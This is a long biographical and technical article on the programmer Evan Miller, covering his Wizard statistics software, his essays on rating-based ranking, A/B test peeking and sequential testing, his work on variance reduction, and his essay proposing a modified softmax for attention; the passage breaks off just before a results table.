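# Evan Miller: from statistics essays and Mac software to language model evaluation at Anthropic

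## Who Evan Miller is: identity, career and software

Evan Miller is a programmer who has published essays on applied statistics and programming at evanmiller.org since the late 2000s. His most widely read essays explain how websites can rank items by their users' ratings and how they can run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of something and compare the results. He also wrote Wizard, a statistics program for the Mac, and a good deal of open-source software. He later joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and there wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The paper applies the statistics of experiments to evals, which are sets of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure a language model.

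The essayist and the Anthropic author are the same person. Miller lists the evals paper first among his own articles on A/B testing. He describes himself as a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic who previously worked as a statistics engineer at Eppo, which sells software for running experiments. Eppo confirms that he worked there and calls him the "eternally famous stats blogger at evanmiller.org". The evidence for his job at Anthropic is his own statement from 2024.

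A different Evan Miller, a mathematician, has published more than a dozen papers on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Catalogues that sort papers by author name can easily mix up the two men's work.

### Career

Miller earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Williams College, worked briefly for A9.com (Amazon's search subsidiary) and IMVU (a social network built around 3D avatars), and spent a few years in the economics PhD program at the University of Chicago. He doesn't give dates for any of these. His early open-source projects included an extension that embedded Google Maps in wiki pages (2005 to 2012) and a load balancer for the web server Nginx, used to spread requests over several machines (2007 to 2014).

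By May 2013 Miller was an independent developer whose income came from two programs in Apple's Mac App Store, which he compares in *Escaping The Two-Star Rating Pit* (Miller, 2013). The first, a mapping program called Magic Maps, cost $20 and averaged two stars for its first six months, which kept buyers away even as he fixed its faults. He concluded that at that price people look at a screenshot, read one sentence and buy the program they imagine. He therefore launched the second program, Wizard, in a $200 Pro version with a free trial, after paying a professional tester for 20 hours of work. It sold about one copy a day and averaged 4.5 to 5 stars. When a bug blocked key functions on Apple's newest operating system, the fix took three weeks to get Apple's approval, but Wizard received no negative ratings because he had put a warning in the product description. Miller credits the price with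 making people read that description. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of price, since Wizard was also a different program and better tested.

The job at Eppo came after these years of independence, and the one at Anthropic after Eppo. Neither ended his work on Wizard.

### Wizard

Wizard came out in June 2012. When a user opens a data file and clicks on a column, the program draws a histogram for numbers or proportion bars for categories, and runs a statistical test suited to the type of data. Clicking on a second column compares the two and runs another test. To predict one column from several others, the user builds a regression model from menus, then moves sliders to see how the predicted outcome changes, and can export the model as a working Excel spreadsheet. The program has no command language. *Mac Statistics Wizard Pro*, a review on the site MacStats, found that Wizard "loads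 in a blink" while the established package SPSS "takes forever to load".

In a letter on Wizard's website, apparently from 2014 because it refers to the 2013 "Year of Statistics" as last year, Miller described the people he had made the program for. The power of statistics, he wrote, seemed reserved for experts with advanced degrees and employers with deep pockets, while everyone else struggled with software "designed by evil elves to make your mind implode". Wizard had a simple interface but a fairly complete set of statistical tools. The original program's App Store listing, *Wizard*, includes t-tests, analysis of variance, logistic regression and Cox models of survival times. It also includes clustered standard errors, a correction for observations that come in related groups, which Miller recommended for evals a decade later.

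Reviewers noticed the speed of Miller's software first. In *Why I Develop For The Mac*, Miller (2013) says he aimed to return an answer within about 150 milliseconds, which feels instantaneous, on a table of about 500,000 rows. He would write a function in Objective-C, then the usual language for Mac programs, and stop if it was fast enough. If not, he looked for a better algorithm or data structure, then rewrote the function in plain C, then in C that divides the work among several processor cores, and as a last resort in OpenCL, a framework for highly parallel computation. He argued that a web application in JavaScript could go no further than the better algorithm or data structure. Moving the work to a server would not have helped, because the network round trip could add 50 to 200 milliseconds. Some of his customers were researchers who could not have used a server anyway, because they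 had signed agreements that their data would never leave their laptops.

OpenCL often runs on a computer's graphics processor, and Miller seems to have had that use in mind at first. But in November 2020 he told a user in the *Wizard User Group* on Google Groups that the OpenCL engine "has always stayed on the CPU". Wizard's fast regressions therefore came from the main processor, and its fast graphics came from Quartz, the drawing system Apple had tuned for its own machines.

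Miller told MacStats that the program was fast up to about half a million rows and still usable at about two million. But one user reported in 2022 that it froze on 1.78 million records in which one variable had about 1,000 categories. The same user had trouble again in 2023 with about a million rows that covered 1,000 by 1,000 combinations. Both tables had under two million rows, so the number of categories probably affects performance too.

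A more basic complaint was that the program had no command language. *User-friendly statistical packages* (2012), a blog post from three months after the launch, describes an analyst who learns that two records got into the data by mistake. Without a stored list of commands, the analyst has to go through every button and menu again. MacStats noticed the same gap but thought it didn't matter in a program meant for quick discovery. Miller partly addressed the problem in the Pro version, which generates commands for R, SAS, SPSS and Stata, so a user can continue in one of those programs and keep a record there. The blog post also objects to pie charts as the default for categories and to tests that appear without being requested. Those automatic tests carry a statistical risk, because someone who clicks through dozens of columns runs dozens of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty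 tests of pure noise looks significant.

Miller announced Wizard 2 on January 5, 2021. It added a view of the correlations across a whole data set, a way to import tables from web pages, and support for Apple's M1 chip. It also replaced the one-time price with a subscription. *Mac Statistics Wizard 2*, a second MacStats review, lists the subscription at $50 a year, or $130 for Pro. Within two days, a user wrote in a thread on pricing that he would not upgrade. Miller kept selling the old program at $99.99, or $249.99 for *Wizard Pro* on the App Store.

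In May 2025 another user asked whether anyone was still developing Wizard, because nobody had posted in the group since 2023. Miller was still developing it. Version 2.0.16 had fixed a view that failed to appear on macOS 14, according to the release notes in App Store's *Wizard 2*. A later update, described in a newer copy of the App Store listing, improved support for macOS 26, which Apple didn't announce until June 2025, after the user's question.

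Miller says that top medical journals cite his statistics software. *Rhabdomyolysis and Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of patients at a university hospital, names "Wizard for Mac OS (version 2.0.20; developer Evan Miller)" alongside a second program, numiqo. Its analysis consisted of standard tests that Wizard offers, such as the Mann–Whitney test for comparing two groups. The study shows that medical researchers use the software, but it is weak evidence that top journals cite it.

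### Open-source projects and calculators

Miller's free software falls into two periods. The older projects were for people who build websites. He wrote a guide to developing modules for Nginx, and one of his own modules, mod_zip, sends a visitor several files as a single ZIP archive, which it assembles during the download. He also wrote the web framework Chicago Boss and a database layer, BossDB, for Erlang, a language designed for systems that handle many connections at once.

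The later projects read and write data files in much the same formats that Wizard imports. ReadStat handles SAS, SPSS and Stata files, librdata handles R files, and libxls handles the older Excel format. The R package haven is built on ReadStat, and readxl uses libxls to open old spreadsheets, so his code reaches many people who have never heard of Wizard.

His website also offers Evan's Awesome A/B Tools, a set of free calculators for experiments. One calculates how many subjects an experiment needs. The others test whether two conversion rates, averages or survival curves from a finished experiment differ by more than chance would explain.

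### The numerical work behind a statistics program

Two of Miller's essays show what it takes to get such results right. The first begins with a gap a few pixels wide. Miller (2013), in *Fixing a Hole in the F-Distribution*, describes a bug in one of Wizard's illustrations. Analysts use the F-distribution to test whether several coefficients in a regression, taken together, differ from zero by more than chance would produce. In his example the test statistic is 0.079 and the p-value 0.924: if the coefficients were really zero, chance alone would give a value at least that large 92.4% of the time. The height of the curve at a point x is

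f(x) = (d₁/d₂)^(d₁/2) · x^(d₁/2 − 1) · (1 + d₁x/d₂)^(−(d₁+d₂)/2) / B(d₁/2, d₂/2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two "degrees of freedom" that fix its shape and B is the beta function. Miller's code started the curve at the origin, on the assumption that its height at x = 0 is zero, and drew a line from there to the first computed point, at x = 0.0125. For d₁ above 2 the assumption holds. But at d₁ = 2, a very common case, the exponent of x is zero, x⁰ equals one, and the curve starts at a height of exactly 1. The sloping first line left a sliver of white beside the axis.

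Miller could not fix this by computing the height at x = 0 like any other point, because the code works with logarithms and zero has none. Removing the logarithms would have been worse. With d₁ = 402, for instance, the formula includes 0.0125 to the power 200, which is about 10⁻³⁸¹, while the computer's standard number format stops a little beyond 10⁻³⁰⁰. The logarithm of that quantity is only −876, and the other terms largely cancel it. So Miller left the formula alone and added a special case for d₁ = 2. His remark that the height at zero is 0 for every other value is not quite right. At d₁ = 1 the curve rises without limit as x approaches 0, and the repaired code would still start it at the origin.

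The second essay concerns functions that most programmers do not have at all. Miller (2014), in *Statistical Shortcomings in Standard Math Libraries (And How To Fix Them)*, points out that the standard mathematical library of the C language cannot support even a t-test, the usual comparison of two averages. Most other languages copy their mathematical functions from C, so the gap has spread to Python, Java and many more. He asked for eight additions, which he named the "Elusive Eight":

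- the incomplete beta function and its inverse, for t-tests, regression coefficients, sample sizes and confidence intervals around averages;
- the incomplete gamma function, its complement and its inverse, for chi-squared tests on counts;
- the cumulative normal distribution and its inverse, for confidence intervals and critical values;
- Bessel functions of non-integer order, for testing whether several groups share one distribution.

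He argued that these are general mathematical functions, like the sine and the logarithm, and that free code for all eight already existed in a library named Cephes. The 1999 revision of C had added the related error and gamma functions, but not the incomplete and inverse forms that statistical tests require. Ten years later, the proposal still interested developers of the language Scheme, one of whom thought the essay was little known but well argued. Pierpaolo Bernardi (2024), in *Re: Statistics primitives*, replied that Racket, a close relative of Scheme, already included the functions in its mathematics library.

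### From an average to an experiment

Miller begins that essay's argument with seven numbers: 24.0, 29.0, 31.1, 26.4, 23.4, 24.1 and 28.2. Their average is 26.6, and he asks what the ".6" means. He doesn't do the calculation because the functions it needs are missing, but it takes only a few lines and introduces most of the terms that his work on experiments and evals relies on.

The variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The squared distances of the seven numbers from 26.6 add up to 51.86. Statisticians divide by one less than the count because the mean comes from the same data, so the variance is 51.86/6, or 8.64. Its square root, 2.94, is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if someone drew the sample again. For an average, it is the standard deviation divided by the square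 root of the sample size, so here it is 2.94/√7, or 1.11.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For these data it is 26.6 plus or minus 2.447 standard errors, or 23.9 to 29.3, provided the numbers are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. The interval is wide enough that the ".6" means very little. Computing the multiplier 2.447 requires the missing functions. A program has to solve I(x; 3, ½) = 0.05 for x, where I is the incomplete beta function, and then take the square root of 6(1 − x)/x. As the sample grows, the multiplier approaches 1.96.

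Now suppose the seven numbers are the minutes seven users spent on version A of a website in a small A/B test, and that the times for seven other users, who saw version B, have the same spread. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1.11² + 1.11²), or 1.57 minutes. The analyst first chooses a significance level, which is the false-positive rate they will accept when there is no real difference. At the usual 5%, they declare a difference when the averages are more than 1.96 standard errors apart, about 3.1 minutes.

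Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true difference were exactly 3.1 minutes, the observed difference would fall below that about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. A power of 80%, a common choice, requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, which is (1.96 + 0.84) × 1.57, or 4.4 minutes. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the experiment can detect with the chosen power. It is slightly larger for groups as small as seven, because the bell curve is only an approximation. Halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many users, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

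An eval can be analyzed the same way, with questions in place of users and the model's average score in place of the 26.6. That score also has a standard error.

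## Ranking by ratings and stopping experiments: the statistics essays

### Sorting by ratings

A website that ranks items by user ratings has to compare averages based on very different numbers of votes. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) starts with two scores that programmers often try. The first, net votes, is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. It ranks an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings above one with 600 positive and 400 negative, although only 55% of its ratings are positive, compared with 60% for the other item. The second score is the share of ratings that are positive. It ranks an item with two positive ratings and no negative ones above an item with 100 positive and one negative.

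Miller's solution is to sort by the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of positive ratings. He took the interval from a 1927 paper by Edwin B. Wilson. If p̂ is the observed share, n the number of ratings and z the multiplier that sets the confidence level, the score is

(p̂ + z²/(2n) − z·√[(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))/n]) / (1 + z²/n)

At the usual 95% confidence level, z is 1.96. When every rating is positive, the formula reduces to n/(n + z²), so two out of two scores 2/5.84, or 0.34. The item with 100 out of 101 scores 0.95 and moves ahead. As ratings accumulate, the terms in z² shrink and the score approaches the plain share of positive ratings. Miller writes that the true share has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the score, but at z = 1.96 the chance is nearer 97.5%, because the true share falls above a 95% interval about as often as below it.

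He devised the method for a joke website and says it has since caught on at Reddit, Yelp and Digg. The claim about Yelp and Digg rests on his own statement, but Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) confirms the one about Reddit. According to it, a Reddit employee wrote to Stack Overflow about the method in February, the month of Miller's essay, and Reddit introduced it after about six months of testing. The cartoonist Randall Munroe explained it to Reddit's users with the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and one downvote, which may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Their Wilson scores are 0.62 and 0.54. *New “Best” comment sorting system* records that the forum LessWrong later copied Reddit's code, and Elastic, which makes search software, publishes instructions for sorting by the same score.

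Reddit hoped the new order would stop the earliest comments from staying on top. According to *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), it didn't. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejected the Wilson score because it ignores time. The formula adjusts for a small number of votes but not for the reason the number is small. Few readers scroll down to a late comment, so it collects few votes and stays near the bottom. Miller partly addresses this problem in his essay, suggesting that a site might do better to count positive ratings per page view.

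### The Bayesian objection and Miller's own Bayesian version

Another objection concerns new items. Bayesian statistics starts from a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. The author of *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a post on LessWrong, would give every item on a site the same prior, a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and sort by the average of the posterior. For k positive ratings out of n, that is

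(a + k) / (a + b + n)

This amounts to starting each item with a positive and b negative votes. The site chooses a and b to fit all its past votes, so the ranking depends on what its items are usually like. For example, one item might have five positive ratings and no negative ones, and another 40 positive and 10 negative. Their Wilson scores are 0.57 and 0.67, so the second item ranks higher on every site. It also ranks higher with a = b = 10, by 0.71 to 0.60, which suits a site where most items are close to 50% positive. But with a = b = ½, which suits a site where items are either loved or hated, the first item ranks higher, by 0.92 to 0.79.

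Commenters replied that the Wilson bound seldom differs much from a standard Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval. One who had ranked vendors both ways remembered differences of no more than 10%. But the Jeffreys interval always uses a = b = ½, so the comparison doesn't test a prior fitted to the site. The poster could not say whether the differences would be large on typical data. *Ranking revisited* also discusses "starter votes", and argues that the Wilson score is too harsh on good new items if their first few votes are negative, which rivals can arrange.

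Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, called his earlier solution "a hack" that worked because it matched people's intuitions about a best-rated list. He now began with a loss multiple L, which expresses how much worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. Minimizing the expected loss leads to a score X that solves

I(X; U + 1, D + 1) = 1/(1 + L)

where U and D are the upvotes and downvotes and I is the incomplete beta function, one of the functions he wanted in standard math libraries. The solution is the point below which the posterior places a probability of 1/(1 + L). With his suggested L of 5, an item with no ratings scores 0.17, two out of two scores 0.55, and 100 out of 101 scores 0.97. The lower end of a 95% interval leaves 2.5% below it, which corresponds to an L of 39, so the 2009 method is far more cautious than the value he came to prefer.

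The new version addresses some of the criticisms. A site can start an item with extra upvotes, for example if its creator has a good record. It can also make votes fade with a half-life H. Each time a vote arrives, the site replaces the old count with old × 2^(−t/H) + 1, where t is the time since the last vote. Old favorites then drop in the ranking, but this doesn't directly show new comments to more readers.

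In *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, Miller (2014) extended the approach to star ratings. He added one imaginary vote at each star level and sorted items by an approximate lower bound for their average rating. With his multiplier of 1.65, an item with a single five-star rating scores 2.40, while one with 50 four-star and 50 five-star ratings scores 4.32. He also used the width of the interval to decide when a site should show an average. An item needs about 31 ratings to justify half-star precision at 90% credibility if everyone gives it five stars, and about 168 if users split between one and five.

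### Peeking

*How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) describes the problem of peeking, which means checking a running experiment repeatedly and stopping when the result looks significant. Suppose versions A and B are equally good and an analyst tests at the 5% level after 200 and after 500 observations. Some experiments look significant at 200 observations but not at 500. An analyst who waits until 500 reports no difference in those cases, but one who stops at the first significant result reports a false positive. Peeking can add false positives in this way but never removes any.

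Miller's best-known figure is 26.1%. It applies to a conversion rate of 50% (the share of visitors who do what the site wants), a new logo that has no effect, a 5% significance test after every single observation, and a limit of 150 observations. He calls this "sort of a worst-case scenario", and for less frequent checks he gives the significance level that the analyst should demand at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%:

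| Looks before the final one | Significance level to demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |

But the false-positive rate can exceed 26.1% in a longer test, because each additional check is another opportunity for a false positive. In a simulated test of two identical ads with a 50% click-through rate and a check after every impression, almost half the runs looked significant at some point, and 85% did so within 10,000 impressions. The simulation used a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom, which also reacts to an uneven split of traffic or an unusual overall click rate, so its percentages don't carry over exactly to an ordinary A/B test. The false-positive rate in an ordinary test also rises with repeated checks, though, and it approaches 100% if the sample size has no limit.

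Miller's remedy was to fix the sample size in advance with the rule

n = 16σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ the minimum detectable effect. The result is the number of subjects in each group, as his later essay on variance reduction makes clear. The 16 comes from the multipliers for 5% significance and 80% power: (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 8, and comparing two groups doubles it. For a conversion rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). If 1% of visitors convert and the experiment should detect a rise to 1.2%, then σ² is 0.0099, δ is 0.002, and each version needs 39,600 visitors. Miller even advised software makers to consider hiding the estimated effect until the end.

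### A test that allows early stopping

The 2010 essay mentioned sequential designs, which allow early stopping under rules set beforehand, as something "someone really ought to adapt to the web". Five years later he did it himself. Miller (2015), in *Simple Sequential A/B Testing*, built on an idea from the programmer Ben Tilly and reduced the test to counting conversions:

1. Choose a maximum number of conversions, N, and assign visitors to the new version (the treatment) or the old one (the control) with equal probability.
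2. Count the treatment's conversions, T, and the control's, C.
3. If T − C reaches 2√N, stop and declare the treatment the winner.
4. If T + C reaches N first, stop and declare no winner.

If the two versions are equally good, the next conversion is equally likely to come from either group. The difference T − C then goes up or down by one with each conversion, like a running count of heads minus tails. This is called a random walk, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it reaches the stopping line within N steps.

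An old problem called the gambler's ruin supplies that probability. A gambler with d tokens bets one token on each flip of a fair coin against an opponent who can't run out. The gambler's chance of losing everything within N flips equals the chance that the walk climbs from zero to d within N steps:

Σ (d/n) · (n choose (n + d)/2) · 2^(−n), summed over n from d to N in steps of two

Miller chooses the smallest d for which this sum is below 5%. For large N, d is close to 1.96√N, which he rounds up to 2√N. A walk that touches the line is about equally likely to end above or below it, so the chance of ever touching it is about twice the chance of ending above it. The chance of ending above it must therefore be about 2.5%, which gives the factor of 1.96 even though the test detects only improvements. If the test should also stop when the treatment is worse, the line moves to about 2.25√N in both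 directions.

To detect a 20% lift from a base rate of 1% with 80% power, Miller's calculation gives N = 808 and a stopping line of 56. If the true lift is 20%, the test ends after 569 conversions on average, against 632 for a fixed-sample test with the same one-sided aim. If the true lift is twice as large, it ends after an average of 336, 47% fewer than the fixed sample. But if the new version makes no difference, the test usually runs for all 808 conversions, 28% more than the fixed sample. A company whose ideas mostly fail would spend much of its time on such tests.

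The sequential test is also less efficient than the fixed-sample test when conversion rates are high, because it ignores the visitors who did not convert. For the same 20% lift, it still needs 569 conversions on average, while the fixed-sample test needs 573 at a conversion rate of 10%, 506 at 20% and 307 at 50%. Miller's rule of thumb is to add 1.5 times the conversion rate to the lift and use the sequential test if the total is below 36%.

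### Should users be free to peek?

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh cite Miller's 2010 essay on the danger of stopping an experiment based on early results, but reject its advice in *Always Valid Inference* (2015). They argue that people watch their experiments because they want to find real effects quickly, that "the user is right", and that the software should change instead. They define an always-valid p-value as one that keeps the stated false-positive rate whenever the user stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

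To produce such p-values, they use the mixture sequential probability ratio test. At every point, the test divides the probability of the data if there were a difference, averaged over a range of possible differences, by their probability if there were none. For a 5% false-positive rate, it stops when this ratio reaches 20. If there is no difference, the ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game, and the chance of that ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20.

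All three authors had ties to Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, and a large commercial platform had deployed the method in January 2015. Miller objected that Optimizely's test needs a parameter estimated from earlier experiments, while his own needs none. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, getting that parameter wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, which suggests that such errors matter little in practice. On more than 40,000 past experiments, their test sometimes needed two or three times the sample of a fixed-sample test planned for exactly the right effect. Their test was typically shorter when the planned effect was off by 30% or 50%, as is likely in practice.

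Miller's test is simple, and nine years later Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues (2024), in *YEAST*, a paper from the fashion retailer Zalando, still describe it as the only other test they know that is rigorous, allows continuous checks and has no tuning parameters. They object that it handles only counts, such as clicks or purchases, whereas a shop also wants to monitor revenue. Their test replaces Miller's line with 1.96√(NV), where V is the variance that each event contributes to the running difference. For independent events that each count as one, V is 1 and the line is Miller's. In their simulation of a moderate effect, their test had 92% power and the versions of the mixture test had at most 76%.

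The Zalando paper also exposes a weakness that is not apparent from the coin-flip argument. One customer can place several orders, all in the same test group. When Kurennoy and colleagues treated orders as independent in real revenue data, their test had a false-positive rate of 12%. The rate fell to 4% when they accounted for the correlation between orders from the same customer. Anyone who uses Miller's version should therefore count each customer once.

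### Are Bayesian tests immune?

Miller's 2010 essay also claimed that with a Bayesian design, "you can stop your experiment at any time and make perfectly valid inferences". He later called such tests immune to peeking. The claim has not held up well, though there is a sound argument for it. A posterior depends on the prior and the data, and the analyst's reason for stopping adds no information about which version is better.

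David Robinson, then a data scientist at Stack Exchange, tested the claim in *Is Bayesian A/B Testing Immune to Peeking?* on R-bloggers. He simulated a feature that lowered the click-through rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, and a rule that adopts a feature once the expected loss from doing so is small enough. The rule adopted the harmful feature in 2.5% of runs with one check after 20 days, and in 11.8% with daily checks and early stopping. When Robinson then drew the true click rates from the distribution he used as the prior, the average loss stayed within the rule's guaranteed limit however often he checked, but that guarantee doesn't cover false positives.

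A more common rule declares a winner when the probability that one version is better passes 95%. *Bayesian A/B testing is not immune to peeking* (2025), by someone who had read Miller's essay while building a testing system, applied this rule to two identical versions. Checking after every 100 observations produced a false winner in 80% of runs. Spotify's 2026 explanation of why it doesn't use Bayesian tests gives the reason. If the prior is flat, the probability that B beats A is one minus the ordinary one-sided p-value, so stopping when that probability passes 95% is the same as peeking at the p-value and stopping when it falls below 5%. Eppo's *Bayes Vs. Frequentism Can Be a Big Deal* also concludes that Bayesian analysis does not automatically solve the peeking problem.

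Some Bayesian designs do control false positives. Spotify points out that the mixture test of Johari and colleagues is identical to stopping on a Bayes factor, the Bayesian measure of how strongly the data favor a difference over no difference. Miller's sentence is correct about what a posterior means and about error rates for particular stopping rules, but it was wrong as general advice to someone worried about the 26.1%.

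### Smaller samples and quantiles: the Eppo years

At Eppo, Miller turned to getting more information from the same number of users. He began writing *You Can't Spell CUPED Without Frisch-Waugh-Lovell* (July 14, 2022) while adding CUPED to the company's software. CUPED, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2013, reduces variance using data from before the experiment. If some customers always spend more than others, the analyst can predict each customer's spending from past purchases and compare only the differences between actual and predicted spending. When past and present spending correlate at 0.7, this removes 49% of the variance and, by the rule n = 16σ²/δ², cuts the number of users needed by about half.

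Miller argued that CUPED's inventors had rediscovered a result from 1933, now called the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Their method first predicts the outcome from past behavior, then tests the residuals for a difference between versions. The theorem shows that a single regression, with both past behavior and the assigned version as predictors, gives a statistically equivalent test. Miller acknowledges that the economist Matteo Courthoud published a similar analysis while Miller was writing his own. *Creating CUPED from FWL* (Wong, 2026) derives the method from the same theorem.

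Miller extended the regression form into a method he named VaReSE. A company that runs many experiments at once can add every user's assignments in all of them to one regression, which removes the variance created by the other experiments. An experiment with effect T and two equal groups adds T²/4 to the variance. Miller thought the method could reduce variance by "a few percent", but offered no data. Ten simultaneous experiments that each shift the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation would allow a 2.5% reduction. If each shifts it by a fiftieth, the reduction is 0.1%, so the method matters only where experiments have large effects. CUPED also has limits. As *against cuped* notes, it can't help with new users, who have no past data, or with measures such as a first upgrade, where everyone's past value is zero.

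*Likelihood-ratio inference on differences in quantiles* (Miller, 2024) deals with measures for which an average is the wrong summary. A company may care, for example, about the 95th percentile of page-loading times, the time that the slowest 5% of visits exceed. A confidence interval for the difference between two such percentiles traditionally required either an estimate of how densely the data lie around them or a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of artificial samples. Miller listed Eppo as his affiliation when the paper appeared in January 2024, and in the August 2 revision he added a footnote that he was by then at Anthropic.

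His method uses the ranks of the observations. The number of observations below the true 95th percentile follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the data, so Miller can calculate how probable each possible rank is. He then finds which pairs of ranks, one from each group, are jointly plausible. For groups of 10,000, the sample 95th percentile has rank 9,500, and in the first step of his large-sample version he moves 30 places to either side. The interval runs from the treatment's 9,470th value minus the control's 9,530th to the treatment's 9,530th minus the control's 9,470th. In a second step, he adjusts the ranks if one group's data are more spread out than the other's. Miller reports that coverage in simulations was close to the intended level, but gives no figures.

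An earlier method, which Miller cites, is also fast. Schultzberg and Ankargren (2022), in *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles*, found a shortcut that lets Spotify calculate bootstrap intervals for hundreds of millions of observations. Miller's interval also assumes a fixed sample size, so his 2010 warning applies to it. An analyst who wants to watch a percentile while the experiment runs needs different bounds, such as those in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019), which remain valid however often the analyst checks the results.

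## Letting attention heads stay silent: the 2023 essay on softmax

In July 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Miller published *Attention Is Off By One*, the only essay listed under artificial intelligence on his homepage. In it, he proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, a formula central to modern language models, and argued that this would make the models easier to compress.

### The formula and the change

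A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads then update each token's list with information from other tokens. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* gives the example of a head that updates nouns with information from their adjectives. In "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest", the head would use "fluffy" and "blue" to update the numbers for "creature".

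To do this, the head gives a score to the current token and every earlier one. The score depends on how well a list of numbers for the current token, its query, matches a list for the other token, its key. The softmax function turns the scores x into positive weights that sum to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Each token also has a value, which is the information it can pass on. The head multiplies each value by its token's weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the current token's numbers. Because the weights sum to one, the head has to add something even when nothing is relevant. For example, the adjective head has nothing relevant to add at "roamed", but its weights over the tokens up to that point still sum to one.

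Miller's version of the function is

softmax₁(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

Suppose two tokens each have a score of −5. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, softmax divides 0.0067 by 0.0135 and gives each token a weight of 0.5. Miller's version divides by 1.0135 and gives each about 0.007, so the head adds almost nothing. If both scores are 5, his version gives each token 0.498, nearly the same as softmax.

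Ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all by the same amount has no effect. The added 1 gives the scores a fixed reference point. It works like an extra token with a score of 0, since exp(0) is 1, and a value of zero. Miller first thought of calling the function "ghostmax" for this reason, and the blog post *Softermax* describes the addition as a "fake token", which receives attention weight but adds nothing to the output.

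### From a forced choice to outliers

Miller's argument builds on *Quantizable Transformers*, a 2023 paper by Qualcomm researchers Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort. A few of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, are far larger than the rest. The paper linked these outliers to attention heads that learn to make no update, or only a partial one. A head can do this by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a value close to zero. Weights & Biases' *Training Tiny Llamas for Fun and Science* cites Miller's essay for the observation that heads use punctuation and spaces in this way.

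Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. One token's weight is a thousandth of another's when their scores differ by 6.9, and a millionth when they differ by 13.8. Training can always reduce unwanted weight a little more by widening the gap, so it keeps pushing the scores apart, which requires very large numbers elsewhere in the model.

These large numbers are a problem for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, shows one dimension of a model with values such as −60, −45 and −67, while typical dimensions have values such as −0.10, −0.23 and −0.38. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest magnitude into 127 equal steps. If that magnitude is 67, each step is about 0.53, so −0.10 and −0.23 both become 0 and −0.38 becomes −0.53. Without the outliers, the steps could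 be more than a hundred times finer.

Miller predicted that the outliers would not form if heads had an easy way to add nothing, but he had not trained a model with the new function.

Some readers doubted that heads needed the change, because a head can already spread its weight evenly over many tokens, whose values then largely cancel out. If n values each have length one and are at right angles, their average has length 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tokens. But it is 0.71 for two tokens, so spreading the weight doesn't work near the start of a text. It also requires nearly equal scores, which may be hard for a network to learn.

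Readers also disputed that the formula was new. Miller had called the missing 1 a bug that people had overlooked for more than eight years, but the PyTorch library already had an option, add_zero_attn, that makes mathematically the same change by adding a token with a key and value of zero. Google's Flaxformer library had a version too. One reader recalled that people had tried the option and found that it worked less well, but gave no data. Miller's contribution was the argument that the change would prevent outliers.

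Code for the function appeared the same month. One implementation, ecosyste.ms' *Quiet Attention* (2023), received 190 stars on GitHub but contains an error. Programs usually subtract the largest score, m, from every score before computing exponentials, which could otherwise be too large for the computer to store. This doesn't change the result of ordinary softmax, but in Miller's version the 1 in the denominator must then become exp(−m), and the code leaves it at 1. For two scores of −5, it returns weights of one third instead of 0.007. Its weights can never sum to less than one half, so a test with this code would provide little evidence about Miller's idea.

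### Attention sinks

Two months after the essay, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave strong evidence that heads have surplus attention that must go somewhere. The researchers wanted models to handle very long texts while storing only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so the meaning of those tokens hardly mattered.

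Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. They cite Miller's essay and give the same explanation, that the weights must sum to one, so the model puts the excess somewhere. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. An experiment in *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) supports this. When every token could attend to all of the first ten, one of the ten still dominated, but it was equally likely to be any of them.

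Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters. One used ordinary softmax, one used Miller's version, and one had a learned token at the start of every text to serve as a sink. The table gives their perplexity on a long text when they stored 1,024 tokens in total:

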